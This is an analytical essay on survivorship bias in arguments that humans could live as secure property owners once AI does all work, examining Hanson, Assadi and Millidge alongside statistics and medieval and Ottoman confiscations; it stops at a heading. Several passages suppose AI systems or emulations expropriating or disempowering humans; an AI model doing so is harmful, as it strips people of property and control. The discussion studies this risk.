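# Survivorship bias in citing old fortunes as evidence of secure ownership

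## The appeal to old fortunes in arguments about AI and ownership

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the cases that lasted long enough to be observed. The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's study of damage to American military aircraft during the Second World War. Analysts could count bullet holes only on the aircraft that came back. If those aircraft had few holes around the engines, that did not mean enemy fire seldom hit engines, since many aircraft with damaged engines had crashed. Wald worked out how to estimate the danger of a hit on each part from the damage on the surviving aircraft and the number lost.

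Evidence from old fortunes is subject to survivorship bias. Anyone can visit a country house whose owners have held the land for three centuries, but the families who lost their land in that time have mostly been forgotten. This bias matters for AI because several writers cite long-lived fortunes when they discuss what would happen to people once machines did all the work. They suggest that humans would live as rentiers, on income from property rather than work. Aristocrats, bondholders, pensioners and universities with large endowments already rely on such income, and some have done so for a very long time.

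The strongest version of the argument starts from the many people who hold a passive title, meaning a legal claim to property or income whose holder does no work in running it and commands no force to defend it. One example is a ninety-year-old with a portfolio of shares. Her neighbours could overpower her, and the economy would produce no less without her, yet they leave her shares alone. She has a protector, meaning a ruler, state, army or political coalition whose power keeps others from taking an owner's property. Her protector is a state whose working citizens want the same law for themselves later. If such arrangements have shielded idle owners from expropriation (the taking of property by a state or other power without full compensation) for generations, they could go on doing so when the workers are machines.

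A few examples are enough to show that such an arrangement could hold. Anyone deciding whether to rely on one also needs to know how often such arrangements have held, which examples alone cannot show.

### Humanity in retirement

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. His students had told him they wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and low in status. Two dozen experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that robots should have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing something. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for people they already knew and liked, a place that valued their skills, cheap goods, and a government that kept predation in check. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about whether it valued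 their skills, but just as much about the rest.

Hanson wrote that once robots far outstrip people, the human position is "much like the case of choosing a nation in which to retire". Humans would have little to sell and would mostly need neighbours "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". He expected human savings to buy a "comfortable if not central" place in a very rich universe, provided that the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans.

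In *Retiring Humans*, another post on the same blog, Hanson describes presenting the comparison to about 70 retirees at George Mason University. They took to the analogy readily, but many thought that only empathy stopped everyone else from killing retirees and taking their stuff. Hanson believes there are also economic reasons, and that people find these hard to appreciate. If empathy is mainly what protects retirees, their safety is poor evidence about how machines that might lack empathy would behave.

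The retirement comparison also reached a wider public. Skenazy (2016) opened *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, a column about a New York debate involving Hanson, with the thought that we don't kill retirees just because they have stopped working.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* applies the idea to a world of "ems", software emulations of human brains that do nearly all the work. In Hanson's general view, as his colleague Bryan Caplan restates it in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans would still live well because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Caplan doubted the book's account of why the owners would be safe. Writing on Econlib (2016), he quoted Hanson's hope that ordinary humans "become the retirees of this new world", secure because ems would share their legal, financial and political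 systems. But ems run so fast that they live through millennia in a single human year. Caplan estimated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be around 40 per cent per human year, which corresponds to about a hundred generations (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39).

Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what came after the year or two his book covers. Caplan assumed the 0.5 per cent figure, and nobody has measured it. The calculation still shows why the length of time matters so much. A species living on its capital would need secure title for far longer than a retiree, who needs it only for the rest of her life.

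### Assadi's historical cases

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, makes the fullest use of history. In *The case for AI property rights*, he proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, so that they come to depend on the legal system that also protects humans. He drops the assumption, made in an earlier proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, that AIs would want to buy human labour. He argues that even if humans were "pure rentiers", AIs would leave their property alone, chiefly for fear that their own would be taken next.

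Assadi begins with a thought experiment about Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that total expropriation would wreck trust in property everywhere. When the podcast host Daniel Filan pressed him on his analogies, Assadi said that he did not count Alaska as evidence, but he does count Soviet "war communism", the confiscations of 1918 to 1921. He told Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, so the confiscations did not cause all of the collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking land, factories and grain from an economy that depended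 on human labour. Filan's main doubt was similar. He said that property rights are useful because they let productive agents get on with their work, which gives little reason to extend them to humans who produce nothing.

Assadi's other cases concern conquest. He offers them against the common claim that a more advanced society typically strips a weaker one of everything.

- Some Indian royal houses that predated British rule kept their lands until 1948. In the interview he names Hyderabad.
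- The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility after the conquest of Mexico, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands.
- The Mongols, as he tells it, planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

These cases show that conquerors often leave property in place, but they are weaker evidence about idle owners. The Chinese whom the Mongols spared worked and paid taxes. By Assadi's own account, Spain ennobled the Aztec royals because that made Mexico easier to run, so the family was still useful. He dates the Indian houses' loss to a year after British rule ended, which suggests that they had relied on British protection. Assadi also mentions that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, despite being vastly better organised, but that man works for a living and so is not an idle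 owner.

Assadi also discusses people who lost their property. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to get Native Americans to adopt modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and the United States could acquire the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". Andrew Jackson's government abandoned the policy and removed the Cherokees and other peoples to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was irrational even from the American point of view, because it taught tribes further west that treaties were worthless. His closest example of a rational total expropriation is Tasmania, where Europeans killed much of a small and long-isolated population in the nineteenth century and sent the rest to a penal colony. He sets this case apart because the technological gap was extraordinary and the two sides had never shared a system of property.

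So he claims only that *total* expropriation is rare. Jefferson's plan, which Assadi regards as economically rational though not necessarily just, would have taken about nine-tenths of its subjects' land. A loss on that scale could ruin people who lived on rents.

In the interview, Assadi and Filan also disagreed about how often conquest by a more advanced group leads to expropriation. Assadi said it typically does not, and Filan replied that he thought it "pretty often does". Assadi answered that total expropriation together with genocide seems quite rare. Both were speaking from general reading, Filan's about the Romans, and neither had a count of cases.

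Assadi told Filan that he did not want to rely too much on the retirement comparison, because humans have particular norms about old people.

### What is supposed to have lasted

Three kinds of fortune come up in these discussions. Dynastic fortunes, such as landed estates and royal domains, pass down through a family. Bondholders and most pensioners hold creditor fortunes, which are claims to payment from a state or a company. Endowments belong to institutions, such as colleges or monasteries, that hold property for a purpose and have no heirs to divide it.

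Recent writing about an automated economy cites endowments because some have done so well. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, with higher returns for bigger funds. Piketty attributes this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and reach more investments. Trammell argues that while this advantage lasts, capital will increasingly belong to heirs rather than entrepreneurs. But America was peaceful and its markets rose over those thirty years, so the period did little to test whether owners keep their property. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, questions the more basic assumption that humans would keep all or most of the capital if AI and robots fully replace labour.

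There is also some confusion about what "secure" means. It can mean that the title stays valid, so that courts still recognise the owner. It can mean that the property keeps its real value. Or it can mean that the owner keeps control, with a real say over what the property does and over the rules that govern it. A fortune can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a bond pays 100 a year and prices rise by 5 per cent annually, after thirty years the payment buys what 23 bought at the start. This is erosion, the loss of a claim's real value through inflation, default or controlled interest rates while the title stays valid. A small shareholder in a thriving company has a valid title to something valuable but almost no influence over it.

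Beren Millidge worries about control and uses the aristocracy as a warning. In an essay on his blog, he writes that landowners on the eve of the Industrial Revolution held almost all the capital, ran politics and lived mainly as rentiers. Industry needed vast investment in canals, railways and factories, so no group was better placed to keep its position if owning capital were enough. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocracy was "at best a minor player". Its decline was violent in many countries but peaceful in many others.

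Millidge gives several reasons why industrialists could overtake the great landowners. The important form of capital changed from land to factories, and industrialists could start with a small loan and grow by reinvesting their profits. A landowner who wanted to buy a share of everything would have struggled, because most of the growth came in new firms that outsiders could not easily invest in. Predictable farm yields had let landlords set rents that took nearly the whole surplus, but landlords did not know what a factory would earn on a given site, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Even investors who owned the new businesses knew less about them than the managers did.

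Millidge also calculates how growth dilutes the original owners' share. If newcomers capture 1 per cent of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that incumbents capture less than 50 per cent, and at exactly 50 per cent, five rounds would leave them with about 3 per cent. The model is crude because it treats each round as replacing the whole stock of capital, but it is right that the original owners' share falls in any fast-growing economy in which newcomers take a share.

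Millidge says that many of the aristocrats' descendants probably live better than they would have without industrialization, and he expects humans who invest well to grow richer even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. His diminished aristocrats and Hanson's comfortable retirees could be the same people. Hanson conceded from the outset that humans would lose their central place, and Millidge describes what that loss entails.

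Millidge calls the comparison an "intuition pump" and does not trace what happened to particular families. When he reposted the essay on a discussion forum, readers argued over what had happened to them. One objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, which seemed to undercut his main example. Another asked about the French royals, the Native American chiefs, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty, and said that people notice the royals who made it and not the ones who didn't. A third commenter gave rough numbers: 168 English and 154 Scottish peers in 1707, against perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in all of eighteenth-century Europe. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the peers are individual title-holders while the European total includes their families, and many minor nobles can never have lived on rents. Even so, an argument based on the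 British peerage leaves out most of the European nobility.

The reply about fallen dynasties also has a weakness, because its author picked them for having fallen. The wealth of today's heirs, even where it is real, does not show whether their ancestors' property titles held, because some of those families may have lost their property and made the money again.

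## How looking only at survivors misleads

Both sides in that exchange picked their families after seeing what had become of them. How misleading this is depends on how quickly owners lose their property, which can be described with two standard measures from demography. The hazard is the chance that an owner who still holds the property loses it in the next year. The survival curve gives the share of the original owners who still hold theirs after *t* years. If the hazard is a constant *h*, that share is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. Half the owners have lost their property after about 34 years if the hazard is 2 per cent a year, and after about 346 years if it is 0.2 per cent.

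Hazards can also change with age. The human risk of death rises steeply in later life, but *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) cites evidence that the naked mole rat's risk hardly changes. Nobody knows in advance whether the risk of losing a fortune rises steeply as it ages or stays about the same.

### A thousand invented fortunes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 fortunes in some starting year, all with idle owners. Of these, 300 have a reliable protector, and 0.2 per cent of those remaining are lost each year. The other 700 have no protector, and 2 per cent of those remaining are lost each year. The risk of loss within each group stays constant, so no fortune becomes safer or less safe as it ages.

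After 200 years, 300 × 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 201 protected fortunes remain and 700 × 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 12 unprotected ones.

| Year | Protected | Unprotected | All | Protected share | Hazard in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% | 1.46% |
| 50 | 271 | 255 | 526 | 52% | 1.07% |
| 100 | 246 | 93 | 338 | 73% | 0.69% |
| 150 | 222 | 34 | 256 | 87% | 0.44% |
| 200 | 201 | 12 | 213 | 94% | 0.30% |

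(Rounding explains why one row does not quite add up.)

The average hazard has dropped by almost four-fifths, although no owner's position has improved. Most of the unprotected owners have gone, and 94 per cent of those left had a protector all along. An observer who met only the survivors would estimate the hazard at 0.30 per cent a year, when the average at the start was 1.46 per cent. The starting average also misleads if applied for too long. At that constant rate, only about 53 fortunes would remain after 200 years, a quarter of the true number.

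Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, worked through the same arithmetic with 80 per cent of the population at a hazard of 6 per cent and the rest at 1 per cent. The combined hazard began at 5 per cent and fell towards 1 per cent. One of their applications was to released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. A mixture of people who had already reformed and people who never would could produce this decline without anyone changing, even though it looks as if each prisoner gradually reforms.

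When a population contains a frailer group and a sturdier one, the combined hazard can fall for a time while the hazard in both groups is rising, because the frailer group dies out so fast. So even if historians found that old estates were changing hands less and less often, every remaining owner could be in more danger than before.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things with long pasts to have long futures. The writer Nassim Taleb treats it as a sign that robustness grows with age. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect can occur without growing robustness. If hazards differ between objects, or if we are unsure what the hazard is, a longer past is evidence of a lower hazard, even for an object that never changes. An estate that has lasted 300 years is therefore more likely to survive than one founded last year, but it may be no safer now than when it was founded.

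### What a dozen old fortunes are worth as evidence

Now suppose that nobody knows the hazards, and we must choose between two hypotheses about the 1,000 fortunes. Under the secure hypothesis, each faced a hazard of 0.2 per cent, and about 670 would remain after 200 years. Under the insecure hypothesis, each faced 2 per cent, and about 18 would remain. An essayist points to a dozen fortunes that have lasted 200 years.

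The usual way to weigh such evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If ownership is secure, at least a dozen old fortunes are almost certain to exist. If it is insecure, the probability is still about 94 per cent, assuming each fortune is kept or lost independently of the others. The ratio is about 1.07, so a reader who began with 50 per cent confidence that ownership is secure should move to about 52 per cent.

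Suppose a researcher instead picks one fortune at random from the list in the starting year and finds that the same family still held it 200 years later. The chance of that is 67 per cent on the secure hypothesis and 1.8 per cent on the insecure one, a ratio of about 38. A reader who gave the secure hypothesis a 50 per cent chance should now give it 97 per cent. One fortune chosen beforehand is much better evidence than a dozen chosen afterwards from the survivors, because the family could have lost it.

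Real losses are rarely independent, since one revolution can take hundreds of estates at once. If there was a serious chance that such an event would wipe out nearly everyone, a dozen survivors are somewhat stronger evidence of secure ownership. The size of the starting group matters even more. If there had been only 50 fortunes and ownership were insecure, we would expect fewer than one survivor, so a dozen would be powerful evidence of security. But the forum commenter's rough figure for the European nobility was in the millions. Even if only a small part of them lived on rents, some of their families would probably have kept their land under quite dangerous conditions.

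### Fortunes that vanished before anyone looked

One source of survivorship bias is left truncation, which occurs when a case enters the sample only if it has lasted until someone starts observing. A family that lost everything in 1750 won't appear in an 1850 survey of landed families, even if the surveyor includes every family he can find.

Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured the effect in a simulation. They generated lifetimes with a true median of 25 and gave each simulated person a random time, from 0 to 50, at which observation began. The 42.4 per cent who died before then never entered the data. Treating the rest as if they had been observed from birth would put the median lifetime at 31.25. Counting each person as at risk only from the start of observation gave 24.44, close to the true median.

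One study reported that actors who won Academy Awards lived almost four years longer than less successful colleagues, but a reanalysis found no significant difference. The first study's comparison favored winners because they had to live long enough to win, while the other group included people who had died young.

The invented fortunes show how large the error can be. Suppose an antiquarian lists the 256 fortunes surviving in year 150, and his successor finds 213 of them in year 200. They can correctly report that 83 per cent of the fortunes that reached 150 years also reached 200. But it would be wrong to report that 83 per cent of all fortunes last 200 years, because the true figure is 21 per cent.

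The standard correction counts each case only from the date it came under observation. *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* points out that this works only if that date is unrelated to how long the case will last. Historians can seldom assume this, because a family that commissions a history of itself or opens its house to visitors is probably more secure than the average family of the same age.

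Adjusting for a fortune's age is not enough either. *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts* makes the same point about patients. It analyzes data from a survey of cancer survivors taken a median of eight years after diagnosis, by which time many people with aggressive disease had died. Adding time since diagnosis to the statistical model does not correct for their absence.

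### Choosing cases by their outcome

Even where the records of failure exist, writers may not look at them. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes criticised her colleagues for selecting cases by the outcome they wanted to explain. In her first example, scholars of economic growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five grew fast while their governments kept unions under control, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth.

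Geddes scored developing countries from one to four on how far their governments restricted unions and strikes, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, more repression went with faster growth. Across the wider set of developing countries, there was no such relationship, and the slope was slightly negative. Governments in slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, but studies had left them out. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory that repressing labour speeds growth, since a fuller test would have to control for other causes of growth.

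Someone who studies only lasting fortunes can make the same mistake. He might find that all the families had careful stewards and good relations with the government, and conclude that this saved them. But the ruined families may have had both too.

Choosing cases by region is common in this debate and seems neutral, but in her East Asian result it amounted to choosing by outcome, because the region had unusually high growth. A writer who takes all his examples of aristocrats from Britain may be doing something similar, since Britain escaped the revolutions that ruined many landowners on the Continent. Long-run stock-market returns have the same problem when they are calculated only from countries whose markets stayed open.

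Geddes also explains why a random sample may not help. Suppose that in the sixteenth century every state that failed to adopt some military innovation was conquered. A researcher who sampled eighteenth-century states at random would find the innovation everywhere and could not learn whether it had helped states survive. Similarly, even a complete census of today's old fortunes would omit the fortunes that were lost.

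The date at which a study stops can also mislead. Geddes describes how the economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after the rate had fallen from 33 per cent in 1959 to 5 per cent and then risen to 10. Hirschman thought Chile was learning to control inflation. Later figures showed no sign of such learning, and the two good years looked like the work of one unusual government. A study that stopped in 1947 would likewise make the Indian royal houses that Assadi cites look secure, because he dates the loss of their lands to 1948.

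Collier and Mahoney argue in their 1996 article *Insights and Pitfalls* that researchers need to worry about selection bias even when they don't care whether their findings generalise. This applies to writers who only want to understand how one particular family kept its land. Explaining why the family kept its land implies that it might have lost the land without that cause, and the natural way to check this is to look at families that did lose theirs.

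Geddes does consider cases chosen by outcome useful for working out in detail how something happens and for suggesting possible causes. In the invented example, a close study of the 213 surviving fortunes would suggest that protectors are important, since 94 per cent of the survivors had one. To test the idea, a researcher would need to know that only 30 per cent of the original 1,000 had one.

### When survivors are the right comparison

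A defender of the argument from old fortunes can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that the question is whether today's owners are safe, not whether the average owner of 1700 was. If today's owners resemble the protected group, the survivors' hazard of 0.30 per cent is about right for them, and averaging in the 700 unprotected fortunes would make them look far less safe than they are. About 63 per cent of the 213 survivors would last another 200 years, whereas 21 per cent of the original 1,000 lasted their first 200.

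Long survival is evidence that a fortune belongs to the protected group. At the start, the odds that a fortune was protected were 3 to 7. A protected fortune is 38 times as likely as an unprotected one to last 200 years, so the odds for a fortune that has lasted that long are about 16 to 1, which is the 94 per cent in the table. We can learn little about landowners in general from a country house that has stayed in one family for three centuries, but its history is a good reason to expect that the family will keep it for some time yet.

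It is hard to show that today's owners resemble those whose fortunes survived. Someone who bought shares last year has not come through 200 years of danger, so still having them is no evidence that she is protected. The resemblance would have to be in something an observer could have seen before the outcome, such as the kind of protector an owner has and what the protector gains from the arrangement. Without that evidence, an estimate has to allow for both possibilities, that today's owners are protected and that they are not. If the chances are even, their hazard next year is 1.1 per cent, and the chance that one of them keeps her property for 200 years is about 34 per cent.

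The example also assumes that every fortune stays in the same group for ever, whereas real owners can lose a protector. Age alone is a poor guide to that risk. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how long something will last from only its present age. With 95 per cent confidence, its remaining life is between one thirty-ninth of its age and 39 times its age. Ord recounts that Gott tried this on the 44 Broadway plays that were running when his paper appeared, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell inside the range. For a fortune that has lasted 200 years, however, the range runs from about five more years to 7,800.

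*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the rule for ignoring what people already know about the dangers. A new play must survive its first reviews, then the point when its backers tire of losing money, then its star's departure, each on its own timescale. A landed estate faces an inheritance every generation or so and a change of regime perhaps once in several centuries. An estate that has come through eight inheritances under one stable government has shown that it can survive inheritances, but its owners have learned very little about what would happen if the government fell.

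### The bias towards recorded seizures

An opposite bias makes property look less secure than it was. A government that confiscates an estate usually has to list what it took, the owners petition and sue, and their descendants write memoirs, so historians have plenty of sources. Hardly anyone has a reason to write about a family collecting its rents for another year.

Even a well-protected class of owners will suffer losses regularly. Of the 300 protected fortunes in the example, about 99 are lost over the 200 years. If all of those losses were seizures, a chronicler could record one roughly every two years, and readers might reasonably conclude that no owner was safe. Together, the 300 fortunes add up to about 49,500 years of ownership, and the chronicle would leave out all but the 99 or so in which a seizure occurred.

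A researcher makes a similar mistake by studying only fortunes whose end is known and dropping those that still exist. In the example, half the fortunes lost within the 200 years were gone by about year 38, but half of all 1,000 were not gone until about year 55. Alligon and colleagues found the same kind of error in their simulation, where excluding every case still unfinished at the end of observation lowered the estimated median lifetime from 25 to about 22.

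Famous cases also distort ideas about what causes seizures, as Geddes's test of a theory of revolution illustrates. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign military pressure helps to bring on virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries whose social structure met the theory's other conditions. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next 20 years, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and one case, Bolivia, that fitted the theory. She granted that other ways of measuring military threat might change the count. But looking only at the most famous revolutions had left out the defeats that no revolution followed. Similarly, a historian who studies only great confiscations may find an empty treasury behind each one and overlook the many rulers who ran out of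 money and borrowed more instead.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) is open to this objection because it uses the landed aristocracy as a comparison. The aristocracy is a memorable example because it lost its dominance. Other groups of idle owners who stayed comfortable through the same years would be less striking as a warning.

Assadi's use of Soviet war communism is odder because the bias there favours secure property. He told Filan that attempts to abolish property rights are "always very catastrophic", and included among Russia's losses almost 60 per cent of the people of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg. He takes this as a warning to would-be expropriators, but people remember war communism partly because it was a disaster. A government that quietly took the property of a small, idle group and suffered no harm would be much less likely to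 come to mind, though that is the case most relevant to his argument.

Quiet losses are missing from the record too. A family whose bonds lose their value over forty years of inflation, or that sells a farm each generation to pay its debts, may leave no more trace than one that keeps everything. So the bias towards survivors and the bias towards dramatic seizures may not cancel out. Researchers can avoid both by starting from a list of owners drawn up before anyone knew who would keep their property.

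## Medieval lenders and Ottoman officials who lost a ruler's protection

Medieval kings often refused to repay their lenders, or took the lenders' property. Historians had usually explained this by looking at the king and his needs at the time. Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, thought this left out the victims, who had their own reasons for dealing with a man who could rob them. He wanted to know how people can guard against abuse by the ruler who protects them.

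Veitch treated the relationship as a self-enforcing agreement. No court could force a king to pay, so each side kept to the terms only while it gained more by continuing than by stopping. A cheated lender could only stop dealing with the king, which was a weak threat if the king could borrow elsewhere. Veitch therefore argued that kings seized property from one group of lenders once another group could replace it. If Veitch was right, protectors are least likely to keep their promises to people they can do without, which would be a worry for human owners in an economy run by machines.

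### The Jews of England

Jews came to England after the Norman Conquest of 1066 under the king's protection. The Church forbade Christians to charge interest, and the Crown barred Jews from most other occupations, so by 1200 Jews did nearly all the lending against written bonds. Koyama (2010), in *The political economy of expulsion*, puts the community at perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 people in a country of about 4 million, with a few rich lenders paying most of the community's taxes. From 1194 the Crown kept records of the loans in locked chests in the larger towns. Royal officers helped lenders collect their debts, and the king could use the records to judge how much tax the lenders could bear.

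No law stopped the king from taking everything, but he left these fortunes in place for a long time. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, amended Veitch's explanation by arguing that a Christian king who seized the loans could collect the principal but could not go on charging interest. Seizure therefore ended the lending and the tax on it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Jewish lenders have £10,000 out at 43 per cent a year, roughly the legal maximum at the time, and need 13 per cent to stay in business. The king can tax away the difference, which is £3,000 a year. If he seized the £10,000 and earned 20 per cent by using it himself, he would get only £2,000 a year, so he does better by protecting the lenders. Then untaxed rivals push the interest rate down to 25 per cent. Even if the Jewish lenders lend as much as before, the king can now collect only £1,200 a year in tax,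 so he does better by seizing their money.

The dates fit this fairly well. Italian merchants began lending in England in 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century. Barzel dates the start of ruinous taxation to 1239 or 1240, when Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' goods. In 1241 royal officials counted every Jew over the age of 12 and sealed the chests to list their contents. Henry then demanded 20,000 marks (£13,333), and a further £40,000 in 1244. Aaron of York's share of the 20,000-mark tax was about £3,591, or about 215,000 days' pay for a farm labourer at the wages of 1300.

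Ovrut (1977), in *Edward I and the Expulsion of the Jews*, shows how far the wealth of England's Jews fell. The value of the bonds in the Norwich chest dropped from more than £4,400 in 1239 to about £590 in 1290. By his rough figures, taxes on Jews fell from about an eighth of royal revenue in the middle of the century to about a twenty-fifth under Edward I. Edward banned them from lending at interest in 1275 and expelled them all in 1290. He let them take what they could carry, but took their houses and the debts still owed to them.

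So most of the property had been lost decades before the expulsion. Barzel's argument is about that earlier loss, and he admits his evidence is "rather spotty". He also could not explain why the Italians, who were wealthy foreigners, did not fear the same treatment.

### Why Edward expelled them

Replacement by Italian lenders is a much weaker explanation for the expulsion of the Jews from England in 1290. The Riccardi, bankers from Lucca, advanced Edward I an average of more than £18,500 a year between 1272 and 1294, about eleven times the average annual tax he demanded from the Jews in roughly the same period. But the Riccardi lent to the king, whereas Jews lent to his subjects and he taxed the proceeds. Ovrut points out that Edward used more than £8,000 from taxes on Jews to repay the Italians. His large debts to the Italians therefore gave him good reason to keep taxing the Jews.

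Koyama also rejects the idea that the Italians took the Jews' place. He argues that they lent only to a tiny elite and did not settle in England, so a knight or villager who needed a small loan could not have gone to them. This is open to dispute, because Barzel quotes a historian of the Riccardi who found them lending to "great and lesser men alike". Veitch put Jewish wealth in 1274 at no more than £6,000 and the Italians' wool purchases at over £23,000 in a typical year. The Italians were clearly richer, but buying wool from abbeys doesn't show that they lent to villagers.

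Historians have offered other explanations for the expulsion. P. Elman argued that the Jews had become too poor to be worth keeping. Ovrut replies that a king short of money would have gone on taxing them as long as they could pay anything. Others stress religion. Sophia Menache traces the spread of the accusation that Jews murdered Christian children, and Robin Mundill thinks that an illness in 1287 turned Edward towards God. Koyama allows that such motives may have contributed, but notes that hatred of Jews was much older than the expulsion. In the 1240s and 1250s Henry III had forbidden Jews to leave the country, which is hard to explain if the Crown simply wanted to be rid of them. Ovrut seems to go too far in dismissing religion altogether, since Edward's order said that he was acting for the honour of Christ.

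Heavy taxes forced Jewish lenders to sell their bonds, often to abbeys and great barons, who could then take the land that borrowers had pledged. Ovrut argues that Edward wanted to stop his rivals from growing stronger through this trade, and turned to expulsion when legal restrictions failed. But by Ovrut's own account the Crown acquired more of these bonds than anyone else, mainly by seizing them from Jews who had not paid their taxes. Edward granted a fortune in land obtained through them to his queen, Eleanor. By Ovrut's figures, the Norwich chest also held little by 1290 that anyone could have bought.

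Koyama, building on the work of Robert Stacey, thinks that Edward I expelled the Jews from England in return for a tax. Edward came back from Gascony in 1289 owing the Riccardi £110,000, and only parliament could grant him enough to pay. The knights in parliament hated the trade in Jewish debts because they could lose their estates through it. Edward had promised to end Jewish lending in 1275 but had not properly enforced the ban, so the knights had little reason to trust another promise, whereas he could not easily reverse an expulsion. Parliament granted a tax assessed at £116,346. The debts he seized came to £20,000, most of which he never collected.

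This fits the date better than the other explanations, although Koyama concedes that the exact terms of the deal are unknown. It also keeps Veitch's point that Edward had found another source of money, but that source was his taxpayers, who wanted the Jews expelled. A ruler can give up the people he protects in a bargain with somebody else, whether or not anyone else can do their work.

If the Jews who still owned houses or bonds in England in 1290 are treated as a cohort, none of them kept that property there. One king's decision caused all these losses, so they should not be counted as thousands of separate failures. They are evidence about owners who cannot defend themselves, but only indirectly about owners who do nothing, since the richest victims were working lenders.

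### The Templars in France

The Templars were a military order founded during the Crusades, and by the thirteenth century they had become major lenders in France. Philip IV expelled the Jews from his lands in 1306 and arrested the Templars in 1307. Barzel notes that both seizures came after Italian lenders had become important in French finance, as Veitch's argument requires. But Barzel thought the French evidence too thin to test his model on, and Veitch left the details of the Templar case to an unpublished 1984 paper.

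The sequence does not explain why Philip acted in 1307 rather than earlier or later. Historians have suggested that he needed money after his wars with England and Flanders, that he believed the charges of heresy, and that he wanted to show his strength against the pope, to whom the order answered. If he was simply desperate for money, any rich group within reach was in danger, however hard it was to replace. Philip also did not keep most of the land. Pope Clement V dissolved the order in 1312 and gave most of its property to another order, the Hospitallers, although the French Crown had held it until then and claimed large payments before letting it go.

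Both cases are famous because a king took everything, which is the kind of selection Geddes warned against. A proper test would also need to include kings who found new lenders and still honored their debts to the old ones. The Ottoman records are more useful because they include families whom the sultan considered ruining but left alone.

### How an Ottoman confiscation worked

From about 1453 to 1839 Ottoman sultans practised *müsadere*, the confiscation of the estates of officials who had died or fallen from favour. No Ottoman law code mentioned it. Before the eighteenth century the government tried to distinguish between an official's earnings from his post, which it usually took, and his personal wealth, which it usually left to his family. It later dropped this distinction and also began to target local notables who had bought the right to collect taxes in the provinces.

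*Drivers and Constraints of State Confiscation of Elite Property* (Arslantaş 2018) documents 1,017 attempted confiscations between 1750 and 1839, using inventories in the Istanbul archives. About a third of the targets were provincial notables, and half were military, administrative or palace officials.

1. When news of a death or dismissal arrived, the sultan and his advisers decided whether to send an agent, drop the matter or ask the family for a payment. They did not yet have a list of what the estate contained.
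2. If they sent an agent, he made an inventory of the property and debts. The government then chose between taking the estate, accepting a payment and leaving it alone.

The government sent an agent in 832 cases, or 82 per cent.

| Outcome | Before an agent went | After an inventory | Total | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full confiscation | 0 | 601 | 601 | 59% |
| Family made a payment | 75 | 127 | 202 | 20% |
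| No confiscation | 110 | 104 | 214 | 21% |

Arslantaş (2017) calls the payment an inheritance tax, but families could often negotiate the amount. His doctoral thesis, *Confiscation by the Ruler*, gives the example of Hacı Hasan, a tax farmer from Bursa who died in 1794. The agent valued his estate at 723,846.5 kuruş. After negotiations, his heirs agreed to pay 300,000 kuruş in three instalments, so they kept nearly three-fifths of the estate by the agent's valuation.

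The 214 estates that escaped confiscation are weaker evidence of secure ownership than they seem. Arslantaş found an official reason for 134 of them. The owner had too much debt in 49 cases, the estate was too small to be worth seizing in 40, and the sultan showed mercy in 33. About two-thirds of these 134 families therefore kept their property because there was little to take. If the same proportion holds for all 214, only about 70 families with estates worth seizing escaped without paying, and the government took everything from about 69 per cent of such estates.

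### What decided how much a family kept

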